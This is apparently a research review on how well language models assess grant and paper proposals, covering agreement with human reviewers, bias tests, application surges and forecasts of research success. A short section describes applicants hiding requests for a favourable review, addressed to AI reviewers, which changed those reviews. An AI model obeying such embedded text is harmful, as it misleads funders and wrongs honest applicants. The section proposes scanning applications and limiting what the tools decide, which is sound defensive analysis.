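Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, tested four models on 70 one-page research proposals by student teams. The rank correlation with the average human score was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.42 for GPT-4.1, 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.28 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Individual reviewers reached 0.58, which Chen and colleagues treat as the human standard. But each reviewer's own score is part of the average, so even if three reviewers gave unrelated scores, each would still correlate with their average at 0.58. The comparison therefore can't show that people did better than the models.

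The study is more useful as a warning against judging a model by how close its scores are to human ones, because a model that gives every proposal a typical score will rarely be far off but can't rank them. Claude's ranking agreed best with the human one, but its scores were 0.83 points too low on a five-point scale, after a prompt that warned against inflated scores. Qwen's scores were about as close to the average as an individual reviewer's, but its ranking of proposals on the same research question was almost unrelated to the human one (0.07).

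Another problem is that language models may favour proposals written by AI. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) describes a test with eight research projects, each with one proposal by a human expert and three by AI models. Four human reviewers gave the human-written proposals an average of 3.52 on a five-point scale and the AI-written ones 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human-written proposals 3.59 and the AI-written ones 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 3.47 and 4.41.

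Both models scored the AI-written proposals close to the maximum for clarity. They didn't give higher scores to text from their own developer's models, so they seem to reward AI-style writing in general. Eight projects are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the human-written plans were weak. But in a call where only some applicants use AI, a bonus of nearly a point would outweigh most differences in quality, since the human reviewers' scores for each kind of proposal had a standard deviation of only about half a point.

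The bonus was much smaller in Chen and colleagues' study, where students worked with AI but remained responsible for the proposals. GPT-4.1 scored their proposals 0.13 points higher on average than those from all-human teams, while the human reviewers saw no difference. The UK applications date from 2023, when fewer applicants would have used AI, so a high correlation on them wouldn't rule out this bonus in a current call.

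Newer models have improved most clearly at writing reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a Harvard study by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who compared 134 paid human reviews of draft papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three former journal editors read a random sample of ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. Finding more real weaknesses should help a model give better scores, but it doesn't guarantee them, because the NIH reviewers whom Pier and colleagues studied also differed in how they turned weaknesses into scores.

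None of these newer tests used real grant applications, which are hard to obtain and often subject to strict rules. The NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to write critiques, and the US National Science Foundation doesn't let them upload proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved. UKRI plans a retrospective trial that will compare AI conclusions about past applications with its councils' decisions. If UKRI allows a current model into its secure environment, the trial could show how much better that model does.

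## What the text of an application can and cannot show

The Swedish test suggested that a model's scores can agree with reviewers' scores to some extent even if the model can't judge the plan of work. To find out what a model responds to, researchers can change one thing in a text and see whether the review changes. The score should fall if they add a serious flaw and stay the same if they change only the style.

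### Planted flaws

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in six computer science proposals to the EPSRC. Each of their 42 changes was meant to weaken a proposal in a known way. They inflated budgets, shortened timetables, deleted evidence of the team's skills, removed explanations of acronyms, and replaced a project's partners with irrelevant ones. To test whether the models would notice a poor fit with the call, they rewrote the call instead of the proposal.

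To protect confidentiality, they ran open-weight models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family offline, in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model read the whole proposal at once. In the second, it grouped related sections and reviewed the research plan, the team, the costs and the ethics separately. In the third, called a "council", the model wrote five reviews in different roles, such as cost analyst and methodological sceptic, then ranked and combined them into one.

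Three other models judged whether each review identified the planted flaw, and the majority decided. Complaints vague enough to fit any proposal did not count. The table gives the share of reviews that clearly identified the flaw, calculated from the published counts.

| Type of flaw | Whole proposal | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
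| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All flaws | 15% | 28% | 14% |

Reading section by section nearly doubled the detection rate. The council used far more computing than the single reading and did no better.

The models did worst on clarity and competence, where many of the changes removed information. Deleting an explanation or a line about someone's experience leaves no false statement to catch, so a reader has to notice what is missing. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models fill such gaps from context instead of flagging them. Some of the clarity flaws were trivial, such as an unexplained acronym that a reviewer could work out. Missing evidence that the team can do the work is much more serious, and at least 89% of reviews failed to identify it clearly.

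The result for fit looks encouraging for relevance screens, but the researchers suspect that the models' training data included many funding calls and that the models reacted to the odd wording of the altered ones. A better test would pair unaltered proposals with real calls that they don't fit.

The section-by-section set-up was also more consistent. Differences between proposals accounted for about half of the variation in its scores, compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the council. The rest came mostly from running the same review again. The section-by-section set-up was harsher too, scoring proposals about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale. Thorne and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that it is more critical and accurate, but a set-up that criticises more will also catch more flaws. The detection rates don't show how often each set-up criticised something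 that was fine.

Experienced EPSRC reviewers rated 500 points taken from human and AI reviews. They considered most of the points valid, and the AI reviews rarely contradicted the human ones. But they agreed with the AI reviews' praise more than with their criticism, and this gap was wider than it was for human reviewers' points. On ethics, the AI reviews raised specific issues such as data protection law and environmental sustainability, while human reviewers usually just said the arrangements were adequate. Such comments may help an applicant revise a proposal, but they do little to help a panel choose between proposals.

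A test of one family of fairly small models on six proposals from one university can't show what the best current models would miss. The method is still useful to funders, because they know what is wrong with each altered proposal and don't need reviewers to agree on its merit.

### Confident wording

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in writing style, which should make no difference to a review. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in several styles without changing its content. One pair of versions differed in how confident the wording was. Another differed in whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers, with correct grammar in both. Six models then reviewed every version.

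Whether a paper was written in a native or non-native style made little difference, but all six models favoured confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version of 21% of papers and only the cautious version of 3%. The same model scored accepted papers above rejected ones about 71% of the time, so a model can rank papers sensibly overall even when wording determines many individual decisions.

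Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals. The cautious versions were unusually cautious, with about 14 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The researchers also didn't show the rewritten papers to human reviewers, who might have reacted in the same way. Even so, the result is worrying for grant applications, where an honest account of what might go wrong is useful to the funder.

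### Field, country, length and age

Larger studies have looked for patterns in the scores that models give to published articles. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) had GPT-4o mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, using only titles and abstracts. They took articles from the same journals in each of five years between 2003 and 2023 to keep quality roughly constant.

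In every field, articles from 2023 scored higher on average than those from 2003. Longer abstracts also tended to score higher. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics scored highest, and veterinary science scored lowest. Among the ten countries that publish the most, Canada had an advantage in every field and India tended to score lowest, but English-speaking countries did not consistently score higher than others. Year, abstract length and country together explained only about 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

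These differences aren't necessarily biases, since good journals may allow longer abstracts and researchers in richer countries have more money for their work. Thelwall and Kurt still recommend adjusting scores for field and year. The age effect hardly matters within a single call, where all the applications are new, but it could distort a backtest that pools several years. Field matters more in an open call, where a veterinary project may compete with a neuroscience one. Adjusting for field assumes that the fields are equally good on average, and the funder has to decide whether they are.

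*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compares two models' scores for 73,489 health and life science articles, a method that can detect bias even when the right scores are unknown. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. That could reflect real differences in quality. But Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did, so at least one of the models is biased. A funder can run the same check by having two models score its applications and looking for topics on which they differ.

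### Do models favour AI-written text?

In the physics test described earlier, two models gave AI-written proposals a bonus of nearly a point that human reviewers didn't give. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* reports that both models also correctly identified the origin of all 32 proposals. But knowing the origin doesn't seem to have caused the bonus, which was just as large when a model scored the proposals before being asked who wrote them. The bonus was largest for clarity and resource planning, and smallest for choice of methods.

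In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review, AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reached a different conclusion after analysing more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences. After adjusting for the papers' quality, it found that reviewers who used AI did not especially favour papers written with AI. Reviews written with AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. This explains why, before the adjustment, reviewers who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but human-written papers only 0.25 points higher.

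That explanation doesn't work for the physics test, in which human reviewers rated both kinds of proposal equally. The more important difference is probably that Sharma and colleagues mainly studied people who used AI, while the physics test had models score proposals on their own. A funder that plans to let a model score alone should therefore check for this bias. It could have a model rewrite some old applications without changing their content, then compare the scores of the two versions.

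### A surge in applications

*Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) reports figures from 12 funders that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon analysed for the journal Nature. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships.

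ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but most of the growth in applications came in 2025. The delay may be because researchers took time to adopt the tools, or because the tools had to improve first. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge that nobody can yet say exactly how much of the rise AI caused, though Wilsdon thinks AI probably caused a significant part of it.

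The Marie Curie fellowships illustrate the difficulty. They received 10,360 proposals in 2024 and 17,066 in 2025, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). About half of the 2025 proposals came from researchers based outside the EU. To explain the increase, Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* points to cuts in American science funding and an EU campaign to attract researchers from abroad. But only 998 proposals came from people based in the US, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships*. Even if none of those people would have applied the year before, they would account for only 15% of the increase. The UK joined the EU's research programme in 2024, which could explain some of the earlier growth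 but doesn't easily explain a 65% jump the following year.

Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of the latest Marie Curie proposals scored below the quality threshold of 70 points out of 100, down from about 20% in earlier years. AI help with writing is a more natural explanation than better advertising, which would normally bring in many weak applicants. But reviewers may also have used AI, which tends to score generously, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

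### AI in American grant applications

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI use in individual applications. The researchers obtained about 5,700 confidential applications, including unsuccessful ones, to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) from two large universities, and compared them with the public records of 131,000 awards.

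To detect AI use, they took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. This gave them word frequencies for human and AI writing. They then treated the sentences in each new abstract as a mixture of the two:

P(sentence) = (1 − α) × P_human(sentence) + α × P_AI(sentence)

The quantity α stands for the share of an abstract's sentences that AI wrote or changed. Its estimate is the value that makes the abstract's wording most probable, so it rises when the abstract uses many words that are much more common in the AI versions. From 2023, abstracts fell into two groups, one with α near zero and one with α around 10–15%.

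The method measures only wording. It would miss an applicant who got the whole idea from a chatbot and wrote it up alone, and could flag someone who only had a chatbot correct their English.

Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's applications with others by the same person, so the results don't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. At the NIH, applications with high AI use (the 75th percentile) had a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher than those with low use (the 25th). AI use had no clear relationship with funding at the NSF. NIH projects with high AI use also led to about 5% more publications in their first years, but not to more highly cited ones.

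The researchers measured novelty by how far each abstract was from those the same agency had funded the year before. To calculate this distance, they used a model that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar abstracts getting similar numbers. At both agencies, applications and awards with more AI use were closer to recently funded work. Awards with high AI use ranked 4 or 5 places lower out of 100 for distinctiveness than awards with low AI use.

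AI's writing style alone doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers had AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts, their distinctiveness hardly changed. But people may use AI more for routine projects that wouldn't have been distinctive anyway. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence, which shows only a correlation between AI use and lower distinctiveness.

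The drop is small, but a screening tool trained on a funder's past decisions could add to it by favouring the familiar kinds of proposal that chatbots may be helping applicants write.

### When everyone writes well

A well-written proposal used to be some evidence that the applicant could do the research, because writing a clear, complete one took weeks of work and some knowledge of the field. The work also discouraged people with little chance of winning from applying. AI lets anyone produce a polished proposal with little effort, which weakens both effects.

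Suppose reviewers would on average give a strong proposal 95 points out of 100 and a weak one 80, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The strong proposal will almost always score higher. If AI help raises the strong one to 96 and the weak one to 94, the strong one will score higher only about 68% of the time. The weak proposal gains far more because the scale has little room at the top. According to European Commission figures, 51% of physics proposals for the 2025 Marie Curie fellowships scored at least 90, and an applicant needed about 97 to win a fellowship.

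Chatbots can help applicants who write in a second language, for whom polish was always an unfair test, and can improve a plan by finding a real gap in it. But if a chatbot has supplied the controls, the timetable and the list of risks, their presence no longer shows that the applicant understands them. This affects both human reviewers and screening tools, though a tool that is given only the text has no other evidence to use.

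### Text addressed to the model

Some submissions to AI-assisted review have included requests for a favourable review, addressed to the model rather than the human reader. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which such requests changed AI reviews. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, and it sometimes treats text in the document as instructions.

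*Navigating AI in funding* (2026), from DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment, reports that most funders forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, mainly to protect confidentiality. Reviewers who follow this rule also can't pass a hidden message in an application on to an AI system.

But many reviewers don't obey such rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which ICML, another machine learning conference, randomly assigned reviewers to a strict or a permissive AI policy. Under the strict policy, 22.5% reported using AI in ways it didn't allow, often because they were short of time or unsure what counted. So an institution that bans AI reviewing should still check submissions for hidden text.

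A funder that runs its own screening tool can use software to search applications for text meant to trick the model before the model processes them. It can also limit the damage by using the tool only to decide which applications people read first. A successful trick then gains the applicant a human reading, whereas it could gain them a grant if the tool picked winners.

### What funders could do instead

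Banning AI-written applications is the most direct response. Since 2025, the NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work. Rees objects in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that funders can't enforce bans and that detection produces many false positives. Detection was perfect in the physics test, but those proposals were one page long and nobody had edited the AI's text, so the result doesn't refute his objection. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written proposals would still accuse 100 innocent applicants for every 10,000 such proposals.

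Rees and Wilsdon would rather put more weight on the applicant's track record, which a chatbot can't write. They suggest that AI could check whether a person's past work supports the claims in the application. They recognise that relying more on track record could give still more money to people who have already succeeded. The Marie Curie fellowships, which had the largest growth in applications of the schemes reported, show how serious this is, because they are for early-career researchers who have had little time to build a record.

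Interviews can show whether applicants understand their own plans. One reader of the Times Higher Education article proposed them, and another replied that funders don't have the capacity. For the Marie Curie fellowships, interviewing two people for each of the 1,610 grants would mean 3,220 interviews. If each took half an hour and needed three interviewers, they would take more than 4,800 hours of experts' time, not counting preparation. The funder would still have to choose whom to interview from about 17,000 proposals, probably by reading the text.

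Caps directly reduce the number of applications. In April 2026, the European Research Council (ERC, 2026) added a year to the time some unsuccessful applicants must wait before reapplying, saying that milder measures had had limited effect. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against the change, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*. Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026) reports that the ERC dropped the change for four of its main grant schemes within two weeks, following concerns that it would "discourage bold ideas".

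The ERC had advised applicants to let their ideas mature. Munger replies in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that ideas can also go stale. In October 2024 he applied to study political influencers on video platforms, who mattered a great deal in the US election a month later, and was turned down. Waiting periods based on scores will also hold back some people who had good ideas but were assigned a harsh reviewer. A limit of one application per person is fairer, and the ERC has one for 2027, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*. But it can't stop the number of applications from growing when more people apply.

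A lottery among the proposals that pass a quality threshold would mean reviewers no longer had to choose between scores of 96 and 97, a difference they cannot judge. Munger objects that people enter more proposals when they think a competition is a lottery, which would add to the growing number of applications. Limiting each person to one entry would partly solve that. Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. A threshold of 90 points would have let half of the physics proposals into the draw, and if AI has raised the scores of weak proposals, many of the winners would have weak ideas.

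## Predicting which research will succeed

Most tests so far, such as the one Thelwall and colleagues ran on UK applications, measured how closely a model agrees with reviewers. But funders want projects that turn out well, and reviewers may be bad at spotting them, so some researchers have compared the predictions of people and models with later results. Models have predicted the outcomes of small AI experiments well, but there is no good evidence yet that they can pick out the projects that will matter most.

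### How well reviewers predict results

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH grants. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, they counted the publications and patents each grant produced within five years, and the citations to those publications. Grants with better review scores tended to have better results, even after Li and Agha allowed for each applicant's past publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, so the panels weren't just rewarding well-known people.

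Fang et al. reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20% and found that review scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output, a correlation of about 0.09. If scores and output both followed bell curves, the better-scored of two grants would be more productive about 53% of the time.

Both findings can be true. Li and Agha found a 15% gap in citations between better- and worse-scored grants, which is useful across thousands of grants but small compared with the differences between individual grants. A few famous papers also account for much of the variation in citations, and no review score could be expected to predict those papers exactly.

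Neither study shows whether reviewers were right about the applications they rejected. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference had rejected. Authors can publish such papers elsewhere, and Wang could trace later citations for about 70% of the rejected papers. Even among these, the papers with the highest average scores later earned more citations than a random selection.

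Wang also tested the idea behind the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017. Choosing the papers with one unusually keen reviewer worked about as well as a lottery. Choosing those with the best average scores gave papers that ranked about 8 percentile points higher for citations. This suggests that a funder with spare money should fund the next proposals on its list. But the ICLR reviewers read finished papers with results, while grant reviewers have only a plan to judge.

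### Choosing between two AI research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict results from a description of the method. The researchers gave a model pairs of methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, without the results. They then asked it which method in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests.

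The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. Without the special training, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models of the time scored around 50%. That is a little better than it sounds, because each model saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the winner both times, so guessing afresh each time would have scored 25%.

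People found the task just as hard. The researchers took a majority vote among five experts, most of whom had published on the topic, for 45 pairs about language models. The experts got 22 right, no better than chance, and the trained system got 29. The difference of seven pairs could be partly luck, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair.

Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, so it wasn't just picking the newer one. They checked because authors rarely publish a method that loses to an old one. Hindsight is a harder problem, because a grant proposal describes a plan that nobody has tried yet. The descriptions in this test came from finished papers, so they described the version of each method that its authors had settled on after trying others.

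The researchers therefore also tested the system on 33 pairs in which one idea was unpublished, and it got 21 (64%) right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system works on new ideas.

A newer test suggests that training on past results matters more than the size of the model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a funder to run on its own equipment. It picked the better of two ideas 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without such training. But they left out pairs with similar results, and most of a funder's choices between good proposals are close.

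Few funders could train a model this way. AI research has thousands of published results on shared tests, so it is clear which results are better, but a foundation deciding between a malaria project and a history of building codes has no shared test for comparing them.

### Ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes in full the experiment from which Wen and colleagues took their unpublished ideas. Experts wrote 19 ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24, all for new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers first scored each idea as a written proposal. The researchers then randomly assigned the ideas to 43 people with research experience, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing up the results. A second set of reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

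| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ones before the projects were carried out. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower, although with 43 projects that difference could be chance. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the reviewers' initial scores were poor predictors of how an individual project would go.

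Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Many of the first reviewers assumed the method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. They rarely discussed experimental design. The second set of reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had never been compared with earlier work.

This is the closest of these tests to a grant decision, because the reviewers scored a written plan and somebody then carried it out. But the projects were short, and the people doing the work hadn't chosen the idea. They also weren't allowed to change the method much, whereas a grant holder whose method fails in the third month can try another one. The final scores were still opinions, although better informed ones.

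Models seem over-optimistic about plans too. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut 1,099 ICLR submissions down to proposals without results, then asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the idea. They took the correct answers from reviewers who had read the full papers. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals the reviewers considered unsound and 92% of the sound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

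If 20 in 100 proposals were sound, the ordinary prompt would reject about 22, of which one or two would be sound. The strict prompt would reject about 77, including 13 of the 20 sound ones. The ordinary prompt is therefore safer for early rejection, even though it looks far too generous. Real funding calls would be harder to screen, because Ho and colleagues left out proposals with middling scores.

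### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments to run. It used eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed an experiment, a separate AI programmer carried it out, and the model read the results and proposed the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same AI programmer and the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

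They measured how much computing the model and the experts each needed to reach the same result. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost about $280 for the model and about $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency result covers seven of the eight problems because the model refused to work on the eighth.

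This is impressive, but choosing what to fund is a different skill. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, and they say the test doesn't cover picking problems worth solving. The model could also learn from each experiment before choosing the next, while a funder often makes one decision and waits years. The experiments in TasteVal also had a clear score to aim for, which a funder never has. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

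The winning solutions were mostly new combinations of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the models' final submissions for essential parts that didn't already exist in the literature, and it found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave models more freedom. Six leading models read recent papers on language technology, and each proposed and ranked five small experiments per paper. Kanke then had all 415 experiments attempted, including those ranked last. Funders almost never do this, though it makes the ranking much easier to check.

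A model's top choice among the five experiments it had written down was the most valuable one 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment it had written down first worked about as well as using its top choice. Other models judged the experiments' value, and the study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would choose better.

Kanke also asked fresh copies of the models to rank the experiments using the paper and short descriptions, much as a screening tool would. The models chose fewer original experiments than a random pick would have, counting as original those that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. The original experiments were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, but they were less likely to come out as predicted.

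In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the funder's problem by asking AI agents to predict which research directions would matter, using only evidence from before a set date. The agents sometimes cited relevant evidence but still made the wrong forecast, so good references in a model's report don't make its conclusion reliable. Anthropic has also built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, but it scores answers against experienced researchers' preferences rather than how the research turned out.

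### When one project holds most of the value

All these tests count each prediction about equally. Funders often can't, because a few projects may produce most of the benefit.

Suppose a funder receives applications for ten projects. Project 1 would be worth 100 points, projects 2, 3 and 4 would be worth 5 each, and the other six would be worth 1 each, for a total of 121. The reviewers would keep projects 1 to 4.

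| | Projects kept | Agreement with reviewers | Recall | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | – | 115 (95%) |
| Tool A | 2, 3, 4 | 9 of 10 | 75% | 15 (12%) |
| Tool B | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 6 of 10 | 50% | 107 (88%) |

Tool A agrees with the reviewers on nine projects out of ten but drops the one that accounts for nearly all the value. Tool B keeps that project, although it does much worse on the usual measures.

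The reviewers in the example recognised project 1, but real reviewers may not. Wang cites a study by Lauer and colleagues of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They compared pairs of grants in which one led to a paper in the top tenth for citations and the other didn't. The more successful grant had the better review score in only 52% of pairs.

The project most likely to succeed can have a lower expected value than a riskier one. A project with a 5% chance of being worth 1,000 points is worth 50 on average, while one with an 80% chance of being worth 20 is worth 16. A tool that correctly predicts which project is more likely to succeed will choose the second. The models in Kanke's study similarly favoured experiments that were likely to work.

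Wang's result on golden tickets should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. On a scale of citation percentiles, a paper that transforms its field scores only slightly higher than a good one. Golden tickets are meant to rescue transformative papers, so they could be worthwhile even if the average paper they save is ordinary.

It is also hard to test whether a tool keeps rare successes. Suppose a funder's last 500 applications include two outstanding projects. A tool with an 80% chance of keeping each one would keep both 64% of the time, but a tool with a 50% chance would still keep both 25% of the time. Keeping both is therefore weak evidence that the funder has the better tool.

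### Slow results and missing records

Wen and colleagues could test their system on ideas newer than its training data because AI experiments produce results within months. A medical funder might have to wait five years or more for results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the model the funder tested would no longer be in use by the time the results arrived.

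Using old grants avoids the wait, but a current model's training data may include their outcomes. An older model's data wouldn't include them, but the model would probably be worse at the task. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 the same way, with its knowledge ending in 2021, it reached only 54%.

Old grants also leave out everything the funder rejected, so a tool trained on their results can't learn how the rejected projects would have done. Wang describes an exception, in which the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used extra money from an economic stimulus law to fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off. Their citations per dollar were statistically indistinguishable from those of 458 grants above it. This suggests that the cut-off wasn't separating good projects from bad ones, though it doesn't prove the two groups were equally good. A funder can also learn about the kinds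 of projects it rejects by funding a few of them.

### What would have happened without the grant

A funder that backs an excellent project may still achieve little if someone else would have paid for it. COSSA (2015), a US group that represents social science associations, published slides on the NIH research that include the question of whether good peer review means giving the best scores to the best projects, or to the best projects that wouldn't be funded otherwise.

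In the simplest case, a project without the grant either goes ahead just as well or doesn't happen at all. The expected impact of the grant is then

P(success) × value if it succeeds × (1 − P(it goes ahead anyway)).

None of the tests above measures the last part. Li and Agha's data show what happened after a grant, not whether the grant caused it. The last part will also be hard for a model to estimate from an application, since applicants have every reason to say they need the money. A funder could get some evidence by asking rejected applicants a few years later whether they went ahead with their projects. Some of those projects will have been smaller or later than planned, and the simple formula ignores such partial losses.

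### Ready projects and worthwhile questions

In *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026), Christoph Trattner and Emily LaRosa of the University of Bergen argue that grant review often rewards readiness more than the worth of the question. They imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language, but has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news organisation to work with. Another researcher proposes to study an English-language system and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English study more feasible. If panels keep doing so, the small language will remain poorly studied because there is so little earlier research to build on.

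The formula for expected impact shows that this could be a mistake even for a funder that cares only about results. Suppose both studies would be worth 10 points if they succeeded. The English one has an 80% chance of success but a 70% chance of finding money elsewhere, so a grant adds 2.4 points on average. The other study has a 40% chance of success and only a 10% chance of finding money elsewhere, so a grant adds 3.6. These numbers are invented, but existing data and early results will often make a project both more likely to succeed and more attractive to other funders.

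Trattner and LaRosa think AI makes the problem worse. As polished writing becomes less informative, panels may rely more on preliminary data, established partnerships and past work, all of which cost money to acquire. They cite a Dutch study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, who compared early-career researchers whose review scores fell just above and just below a funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied less often. Bol and his colleagues found no sign that the winners' later funding came from achievements that the first grant had made possible.

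The study is good evidence that early funding attracts more funding, but it doesn't show that panels give readiness too much weight, because a team with data and experience is often more likely to finish the job. Trattner and LaRosa accept that experience matters, but they want funders to offer small preparation grants for worthwhile questions that can't yet support a competitive application. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty they would remove. In their example, the first year's money might pay for building a dataset and finding a news organisation.

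A screening tool could score the worth of the research question and the readiness of the project separately, so that staff could look for applications that score high on one and low on the other, which a single score would not show. But the worth of a question is harder to judge from an application than readiness is, and a model trained on past awards would have learned mostly from projects that were ready.

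## Tools for funders of AI safety: Manival and others

Funders of AI safety, meaning work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, rarely find out whether their grants succeeded, because nobody can count the disasters that a grant prevented. These funders also have few staff and expect to have much more money soon. Some have begun to use AI for research and ratings, but none appears to have published a test of automated triage.

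### More money than grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, a large US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with its main donor's money. Its recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. The funder had closed an open call for proposals partly because it lacked the staff to run it.

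Readers of the appeal disputed the shortage. One estimated that the field had about 50 full-time grantmakers for 1,400 workers, or one for every 28, and asked why that wasn't enough. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing new people into the field, which this ratio doesn't capture. The funder wants new staff to spend much of their time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. A screening tool can't do that work because there are no applications to read yet.

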